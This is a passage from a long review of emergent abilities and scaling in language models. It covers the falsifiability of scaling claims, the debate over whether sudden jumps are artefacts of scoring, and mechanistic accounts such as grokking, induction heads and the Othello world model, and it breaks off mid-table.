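Sutton's distinction is sound, but the two kinds of prediction overlap. A network that predicts the written result of an experiment it has never seen described has in effect predicted what happened. Researchers have also found some internal models in networks, such as a representation of the board in a network trained on Othello moves. Experiments on particular abilities are needed to determine how far such models extend to the rest of the world.

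The words "well enough" are a bigger problem for the argument. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, although those models were far less capable than people at most other tasks. So predicting better than people is not enough for human-level intelligence. Supporters of the argument can reply that much better prediction would be enough, but then they need to say how much better. The loss at which a network would have to understand the people who wrote its training text might be lower than any that developers can reach with the text they have.

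In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Bruce Rushing and Javier Gomez-Lavin (2024) examine another line of support for this argument, which they call the compression hypothesis. It holds that a network that predicts new text well must have found a simple summary of the text it was trained on, and that the simplest summary is a simulation of whatever produced that text. They reply that "simple" has a technical meaning in learning theory, where it refers to how many different patterns a family of models can fit. The family sin(*ωx*), for example, has only one parameter but can fit arbitrarily complicated patterns if *ω* is large enough. A model can therefore be simple in one sense and not in another, and neither sense obviously means "a simulation of the world". They conclude that the hypothesis has some experimental support but needs much more testing.

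### The bitter lesson

Much of the confidence in scale comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

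Sutton describes the same pattern each time. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. He attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. The computation available during a single project is roughly fixed, so using human knowledge is the obvious way to do better, but over a slightly longer period the available computation grows enormously.

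This history supports the expectation that more computation will keep helping, and it makes learning from text more promising than writing down rules of grammar and reasoning. It does not show that more computation will eventually produce intelligence. In each case researchers had a definite goal, such as winning at chess, and a way to measure success. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. Sutton also selected cases in which more computation succeeded, so they do not show how often large increases have failed to solve a problem.

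It is also unclear whether language models are an example of the lesson. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that they use massive computation but also incorporate a great deal of human knowledge, since people wrote the text they are trained on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost. If he is right, more computation will still lead to better systems, but those systems will not simply be larger versions of current models.

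### Whether the scaling hypothesis can be tested

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask what evidence could show that the scaling hypothesis is false. They call its loss version "weak" and its ability version "strong", terms unrelated to weak and strong emergence. The loss version is falsifiable, because the loss might stop falling as computation grows. But they consider it uninteresting by itself, since few people would care about the loss if it were unrelated to what models can do.

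The loss version is falsifiable only if someone fixes the exponent and the floor in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a power law with an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35. If we take that range literally, the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured already refutes it. If the exponent and the floor are left open, a researcher can fit even a curve that levels off by raising the floor afterwards. The forecast of 2.74 for the spiking network did not have this problem.

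They argue that the ability version cannot be falsified, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Its supporters often treat unpredictability as part of what makes an ability emergent. If a larger model gains no new ability, they can say a still larger one is needed, and if it gains an unexpected ability, they can count that as a success. Psychologists such as McClelland are in a better position because they start from abilities people are known to have and compare explanations of them.

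A more exact forecast avoids this objection. Someone could predict that a model trained with 10²⁷ operations will give the exact answer to at least 90% of 1,000 new six-digit multiplications without a calculator. If it answers only 62% correctly, the forecast is false. The forecaster should also specify the kind of training text and the instructions the model will receive, so that nobody can blame them later if the forecast fails. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend this sort of exactness and suggest that researchers register their predictions before running the experiment.

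One failed forecast would not refute the general claim that abilities grow with scale, since its supporters could say they had chosen the wrong task or size. They could test the claim more rigorously, without a theory of emergence, by using one stated method to make many forecasts. If the method gives each of fifty abilities an 80% chance of appearing, about forty should appear. If only ten do, the method is flawed.

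Forecasts about intelligence also depend on what the tests measure. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists take this as evidence that the parts measure something in common. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that the scores of language models lack this pattern, so reports that one model had an IQ of 150 and another an IQ of 100 meant very little. They do not conclude that the models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers. But unlike a forecast about multiplication, which can be checked with just an answer key, a forecast about intelligence requires prior agreement on which tasks count and why.

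Good forecasts of this kind also require abilities to change with scale in some regular way. The loss changes regularly, but some researchers have reported abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Others attribute these jumps to how those researchers scored the answers.

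## Abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow

Research on language models usually uses "emergent" in a narrower sense that dates from 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of test scores against scale, the scores stay close to the level of random guessing until some size, then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to Anderson's *More Is Different*. By McKenzie's count, other researchers cited their paper more than 5,500 times in four years.

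The 2022 definition compares a large model with smaller models, whereas the minimal definition compares it with its own parts. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model answer 30%, 50% and 70% of a set of spelling questions correctly. Spelling is emergent by the minimal definition, because no single parameter can spell, but not by the 2022 definition, because even the small model can spell to some extent. Butterfield's definition is closer to the 2022 one, since it can also compare a system with smaller systems. But he thinks people can often deduce emergent behaviour, while Wei and colleagues say nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

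### The early examples

The best-known example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 2020. A model with 6 billion parameters got about 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasts such abilities with the loss, which falls predictably as models grow.

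Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. One was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later kept largely the same design and did clearly better than chance with 540 billion parameters but not with 62 billion, so in this case a larger scale was enough.

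A larger model was not always necessary. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while two older models with more than twice as many parameters did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data and a better way of representing digits. They also report that addition appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3, where accuracy was still only 8%, but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. They say they are not claiming that any ability requires a specific scale.

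### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes an answer one token at a time. If each token is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then an answer of *L* tokens is entirely correct with probability

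*p*ᴸ.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of fully correct answers rises by only 11 percentage points, but when accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.99, that share rises by about 80 points. Steady improvement in accuracy per token therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success.

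Small tests make the effect stronger. A model in the top row of the table answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A researcher who sees that score may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

If every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit, which is a much steadier rise. The largest GPT-3 model also had 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so nobody could see how accuracy changed between those sizes.

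Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. When a model adds two numbers, for example, a mistake in carrying can make more than one digit wrong. They use the formula as an approximation and tested its predictions in several ways.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on problems with longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. The paper then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, inserted or deleted to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

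They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule accepts only an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because it depends on how many tasks used those rules. In a better test, they rescored LaMDA's answers on some of the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which takes account of the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

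Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only if several in a row were right.

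The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump without any sudden change in the networks, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Berti and colleagues criticise the use of edit distance to score arithmetic. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too low. Havlík likewise thinks the dispute is partly about which scores reflect mastery of a task. People who use a model for bookkeeping need the whole number to be right, so the jump in exact answers matters to them even if gradual improvement in the digits explains it.

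They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues drew some of their smooth curves on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the jump disappears, but a weaker one of the claim that the improvement is predictable, because people can extrapolate a steep curve if they know its formula and the smaller models score above zero.

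A stronger reply is that some jumps remain when the scoring gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four examples from Wei's data, including questions about the periodic table and translation from French to English. The translation example is doubtful because its scoring method, BLEU, is itself abrupt, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. BLEU counts the sequences of up to four words that a translation shares with a reference translation, so it can give zero to a perfect three-word translation, which contains no sequence of four.

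*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including the word length and vocabulary of small models' output. A single badly chosen scoring rule could not easily explain these simultaneous changes, but a change in vocabulary is not in itself an ability to perform a task.

### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose that abilities depend on a model's loss rather than its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular points during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

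Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved from the start. The other four consisted of exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

Du and colleagues checked whether scoring could explain the bend. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

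(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

On the examination questions, the models scored no better than 0.75 until their loss passed the same threshold. The probability they gave to the correct option also stayed at the level of guessing until then. This is good evidence that jumps don't come only from all-or-nothing scoring.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition accounts for cases in which a small model outperforms a large one. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, after training on more and better-filtered text.

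The figure of 2.2 applies only to the researchers' own models. The loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so another developer cannot use the same number. The researchers also warn that further reductions in loss may not bring new thresholds.

Berti and colleagues describe a case in which loss predicted test scores poorly. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to adapt it to Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version on only the new language and another on the new language plus some English. The two versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. Du and colleagues had compared only models trained on the same text, so this result limits their finding but does not contradict it.

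### Differences between training runs

Developers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size, varying only the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the training data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

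At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. The proportion of successful networks rose gradually with size, but someone who trains only one network of each size can still see a jump. If 20% of the smaller networks succeed and 80% of the larger ones do, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds. Another researcher using different random numbers might see no jump between the two sizes.

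The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on the loss, so an all-or-nothing score had not created the split. Each network had either learned the general method or not. Highly successful networks first appeared at three layers, although most three-layer networks still failed. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could easily overestimate the scale that an ability requires.

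Researchers found a similar pattern in a real language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They randomised its final layers 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and examination questions. Some copies then scored near zero on MMLU, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The main difference was whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format. All 80 copies of a model three times as large learned to do so. Nobody has repeated the experiment by training hundreds of large models from scratch, because it would cost far too much.

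Sun and Wang (2025) looked for jumps in the scores of several thousand publicly available models and found only gradual changes on all 12 benchmarks they examined. This does not rule out jumps in individual model families, because the average over all families rises gradually if each one improves suddenly at a different size.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many of the early tests used few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the question. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from such examples without changing the model's parameters. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ability could account for the reported emergent abilities by giving models from four families 22 tasks without examples in the prompts.

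Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on nearly all the tasks. The two exceptions were questions about Hinduism, which depend on memory, and a grammar test that used nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that most of the supposedly emergent abilities were in-context learning, and that the models had not acquired separate abilities to reason.

Berti and colleagues doubt that this conclusion still applies, because later models are much more capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 96.4% of the problems in a benchmark of school mathematics. High scores do not settle the question, since a model could achieve them through in-context learning or by other means. The experiment did show that researchers should test models with and without examples before they say which ability has appeared.

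Even if Lu and colleagues are right, in-context learning itself still needs explaining. Two solved sums in a prompt show that the task is addition, but they do not contain the answers to other sums. The network must already be able to add, or to work out how.

### Forecasting scores from smaller models

If jumps result from coarse scoring, researchers should be able to forecast them with a finer measure. Hu and colleagues (2023) did this by letting a model attempt each problem a very large number of times. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts would score zero on an ordinary test, but with enough attempts researchers can measure its success rate and track how it grows with scale. They tested the method only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

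*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tests a forecast of how models score on questions that take several steps to answer. The scores of 19 models stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a linear trend to the scores of all but the five best models and used it to predict how those five would score on each step. The forecasts were accurate for all the intermediate steps but failed for the final one, even though in one set of questions this was a simple division. The researchers suspect that errors had built up over the earlier steps. If so, the models did not suddenly learn to divide, but forecasting the final answers would still require a model of how the errors accumulate.

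Another method, used by Chen and colleagues (2024), fits one formula to predict the loss from the computation and a second to predict the test score from the loss. Berti and colleagues report relative errors of about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion. These forecasts were for scores beyond thresholds the researchers already knew. Predicting an unknown threshold is harder, because models below it all perform at the level of guessing.

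Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the threshold. They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. They measured how much the threshold moved as they added training data, and used this to estimate where it would be for models without the extra training. The method works for models up to about four times the scale of those tested. The largest GPT-3 model took about 13 times as much computation to train as the next largest, so the method could not have covered that gap.

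Gu and colleagues (2025) forecast which facts a model will learn. They mixed short invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that a model learns almost none of them if they make up too small a share of the text. Above a certain share it learns them quickly. Their explanation is that a model has a limited capacity, and training devotes it to whatever reduces the loss most. The frequency a fact needs in the training text then follows

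*f* ∝ 1/*M*^(*α*+1),

where *M* is the size of the model and *α* is the exponent with which its loss on web text falls. If *α* were 0.3, a model ten times as large could learn facts that appear about a twentieth as often. The relationship also held for facts from Wikipedia in several families of models. It is an example of a sudden change that researchers can predict, because they have a theory of what causes it.

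To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a researcher has to predict the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one, a further difficulty that Schaeffer and others described in 2024. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but incorrectly if they have 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15.

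Averaging can hide a trend too. Wu and Lo (2024) divided test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the overall score stayed flat until both were rising. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends separating questions by difficulty before claiming that an ability is emergent. Wu and Lo forecast the two groups separately and did better than researchers who fitted one S-shaped curve to the total. But they identified the hard questions from the results of existing models, which can't be done for an entirely new task.

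Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a program on past BIG-Bench results to predict language models' scores. It explained more than 95% of the variation in scores it had not seen, but it did worse on new combinations of tasks and model families. Emergent abilities were also harder to predict than others.

### What the dispute means for predictions of intelligence

According to Wei and colleagues, it follows from their definition that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If every smaller model scores no better than guessing, a researcher who extends the trend will predict that larger models will do no better. This holds only for the score being extrapolated. In Hempel and Oppenheim's terms, a jump in exact answers may be emergent relative to smaller models' exact-answer scores, but not relative to their accuracy per token together with the formula *p*ᴸ.

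This makes it odd to predict that intelligence will emerge in the sense used by Wei and colleagues. Anyone who supports the prediction by extrapolating the scores of smaller models assumes that the ability can be predicted this way, which would mean it is not emergent. The prediction could still be true, but the evidence would have to come from somewhere else, such as a theory of how the ability arises.

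An ability can be predictable and still be emergent in the part-whole sense. The ability to add belongs to the network and not to any single parameter, however gradually it improved. Quanta Magazine reported that Schaeffer's results suggest addition "isn't emergent", but explained that it was using the word to mean a sudden, unpredictable jump. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments compared large models with small ones, so they did not test that claim.

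The record of past emergence gives some reason to expect new abilities from larger models, but not to expect any particular one. Wei listed 137 emergent abilities, and Wei and colleagues describe the tasks that models could not yet do as "prime candidates" for future emergence. Comparing word meanings was one such task until a larger model, PaLM, succeeded at it. But a list of abilities that appeared leaves out those that did not. At the time, the largest models still scored no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues accept that some abilities may never emerge or may level off too low to be useful.

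The forecasting methods are more informative, but each needs a task with known answers and smaller models that show some measurable progress on that task or a related one. Researchers have both for arithmetic, but they have not yet agreed on which tasks would measure intelligence.

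## Explaining how particular abilities arise in training

A theory of how an ability arises could help researchers predict it even when smaller models show no sign of it. Researchers have developed such theories for a few abilities, mostly in small networks trained on artificial tasks. A full explanation describes what the network computes, which of its parts do the computing, and why training produces those parts. The ability is still emergent by the minimal definition, but researchers can explain it without calling it emergent.

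### Modular addition

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks like addition modulo 12, in which the count restarts at 0 on reaching 12, so that 9 + 5 = 2, as on a clock. The networks memorised the training examples but failed on new ones. Much later, with no new data, they suddenly got the new ones right too, an effect the researchers called "grokking". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

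Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training sum correctly, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%.

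The finished network adds by rotating, much as the hand of a clock does:

1. It turns each number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. It combines the two numbers with the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching rule for sines. This gives the sine and cosine of the total angle.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The score is highest for the right answer, because full turns make no difference to the cosine.

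The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If it used only *k* = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it would score 0.998. With all five values, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it score about −2.

The researchers checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

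They then re-examined the training run using two new measures. One is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, and the other is its loss on the training sums when it can use everything except them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, both measures showed it switching to rotation, although its results on the test sums barely changed. The memorised answers then faded, and test accuracy jumped.

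The switch happens because of weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking the parameters. Rotation works with smaller parameters than a memorised table does, so weight decay favours it. The networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar pressure. With enough training data, the delay between learning the training sums and learning the test sums disappeared. This explanation passes Woodward's test because it shows what would have happened under different conditions.

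The explanation still does not predict when the jump will come, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to calculate this. Their measures also depend on the five frequencies, which they found by examining the finished network, so they could measure the gradual, hidden progress only in hindsight.

Later work extends the explanation to another kind of network and to multiplication. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images, learned the same trigonometric method for sums presented as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Multiplication had previously seemed to need a messier algorithm. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to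 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, the network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for the same sums. Two networks with the same ability may therefore need different explanations.

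Havlík doubts that a mechanistic explanation satisfactorily demystifies emergence. He suggests that if grokking occurs in similar form across many subjects, it may be a regularity or even a law. Such a law would be valuable, but it would have to state the conditions for grokking. The conditions known so far, such as weight decay and limited data, come from the kind of experiment he considers insufficient.

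### Induction heads

If many abilities of language models depend on in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt, then explaining it would help explain those abilities. The best candidate for an explanation is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied in 34 transformers. An induction head is a kind of attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, and it continues patterns that have already occurred. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

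To repeat "sat" after a second "cat", the model needs two attention heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "sat" also carries the information "preceded by cat". When "cat" appears again, the other head attends to that position and raises the probability of "sat". The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, so it is not a memorised list of common phrases.

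The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th, which should be lower if the model uses what it has read. The difference was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and then stayed there, in both large and small models. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

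The models' mistakes changed too. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Until then, "Dursley" had followed "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues altered the design of the transformer. One-layer models normally cannot form induction heads, and they learned little from context. When each head was allowed to blend information from the current and previous tokens, one-layer models could form induction heads and developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from small, trained attention-only models, and almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

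The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each training run. They point out that the models might have learned at that time to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) supports the causal account in another small transformer. That network first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its prompt, and its loss then fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

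### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Neither case explains how sudden changes in particular abilities fit with a total loss that falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. Their model makes three assumptions:

- A network has either learned a piece or not.
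- It learns the most useful pieces first.
- The frequency with which prediction needs each piece follows a power law, so that piece number *k* is useful in a share of cases proportional to 1/*k*^(*α*+1).

Suppose *α* is 1, so the second skill is useful a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. Suppose also that the network learns a skill after 100 relevant examples, and that the skill then removes all the avoidable loss in the cases that need it.

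| Skills learned | Share of cases that need the last one | Training examples required | Avoidable loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 160 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.61% | 16,000 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 1.6 million | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 160 million | 0.061% |

Each skill in this example appears suddenly, but the tenth lowers the total loss by only 0.6 percentage points and the hundredth by 0.006, so the steps together look like a smooth curve. After *n* skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*α*, which is a power law. Here, learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth and requires a hundred times as many examples.

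Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network received a string of 100 bits and had to learn which three of them mattered and whether the number of ones among those three was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, with the drop coming earlier for more common subtasks. The average loss followed a power law.

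The pattern is less clear in real language. In the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, the loss on some tokens drops at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens falls at several sizes. The researchers interpret tokens of the second kind as needing several skills. They also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that depended on the same parameters. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. Based on how loss falls with model size, they expected the sizes of the groups, ranked from largest to smallest, to follow a power law with an exponent of 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

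That agreement is too rough to confirm the model. The researchers call it risky to assume that *everything* a network learns comes in separate pieces, and a smooth process might describe language models more simply. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps. It proposes an alternative "Domino" model, though that does not fully describe scaling either.

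### Why a skill can arrive suddenly

The quantisation model assumes that skills arrive suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive it. In their model the strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, *a* and *b*, from successive layers. If *S* is full strength and *p* is the frequency of the skill in the training data, then training changes the parameters at rates proportional to

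d*a*/d*t* = *pb*(*S* − *ab*) and d*b*/d*t* = *pa*(*S* − *ab*).

Each parameter speeds up the growth of the other. While both are small, the skill barely develops. As they grow, it develops faster and faster, then levels off near full strength, which produces an S-shaped curve.

Suppose a skill starts at 1% of full strength and reaches 50% at step 1,000. The equations put it at 9% at step 500 and 91% at step 1,500. If it instead starts at a millionth of full strength and still reaches 50% at step 1,000, it is at 0.1% at step 500 and 99.9% at step 1,500, so a smaller starting value makes the change more abrupt. A skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn.

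The researchers compared the model with a two-layer network learning five of the odd-or-even subtasks. They fitted one constant to a network learning a single skill, and the equations then predicted when the five-skill network would learn each skill. They did the same for data and network size, and found that a skill needed about 800 relevant examples and about four hidden units. The forecasts of the size at which an ability appears were less reliable than those for training time, because some networks used their units on rarer skills before more common ones.

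Nam and colleagues give their model the list of skills in advance, while a real network has to discover them. They also treat the skills as independent, so the model does not cover abilities that depend on complicated interactions among skills.

### Learning which words go together

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, study a case where the pieces do depend on one another. They invented a language with a grammar and restrictions on which words can go together (a man can walk, for example, but a telephone can't). As they trained transformers on more sentences, performance on several narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once the models had learned the grammar and the restrictions.

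Under one definition, an ability is emergent only if several tasks improve together and the improvement coincides with the model learning some structure in the data. This is more demanding than Wei and colleagues' definition, and it requires researchers to identify the structure.

The percolation model treats things and properties as points in a network, with a link between a thing and a property when they occur together. If "man" occurs with "tall" and "walks", and "woman" occurs with "walks", the links suggest that a woman can be tall even if no sentence has mentioned a tall woman. With only a few links, knowledge is split into small, separate groups. Above a threshold, most of the groups join, as in a random network. For *n* things and *m* properties linked at random, the threshold is about √(*nm*) links, or 600 for 900 things and 400 properties. Having four times as many properties doubles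 the threshold to 1,200.

Lubana and colleagues used a percolation model to predict how the jump would shift when they changed the structure of the data, and the prediction matched their experiments. They say that researchers can "at times" build such a theory, if they can describe what the model is learning. Lubana and colleagues could describe it because they had written the language themselves.

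### The Othello network

Researchers can also look for a structure that is not given directly in a network's training data. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of moves such as "C5, D6", without giving it the rules or a board. After it had trained on 20 million random games, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

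The researchers trained the network without any game that began with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on full games, its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to infer each square's contents from the first network's internal activity. At best the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training and not from the probe. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity until the probe reported a different colour on one square. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

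*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network uses a simpler code, recording each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. The researchers could change the network's representation of the board by adding a suitable list of numbers to its activity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board representations in seven language models, with up to 99% accuracy.

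In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued on LessWrong that the network works out the board using many separate rules of thumb. Such a rule might apply only when someone has just played A4 and the neighbouring squares are occupied in a certain way. This is compatible with the interventions, which show that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but not how it works the board out. A program with the general rule for trapping discs would handle any position, whereas a collection of special rules could fail in unusual positions that none of them fits.

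### Kinds of explanation

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies them to research on in-context learning and grokking. The table uses the same axes to compare four of the cases above.

| Case | Level | Analysis | Time | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
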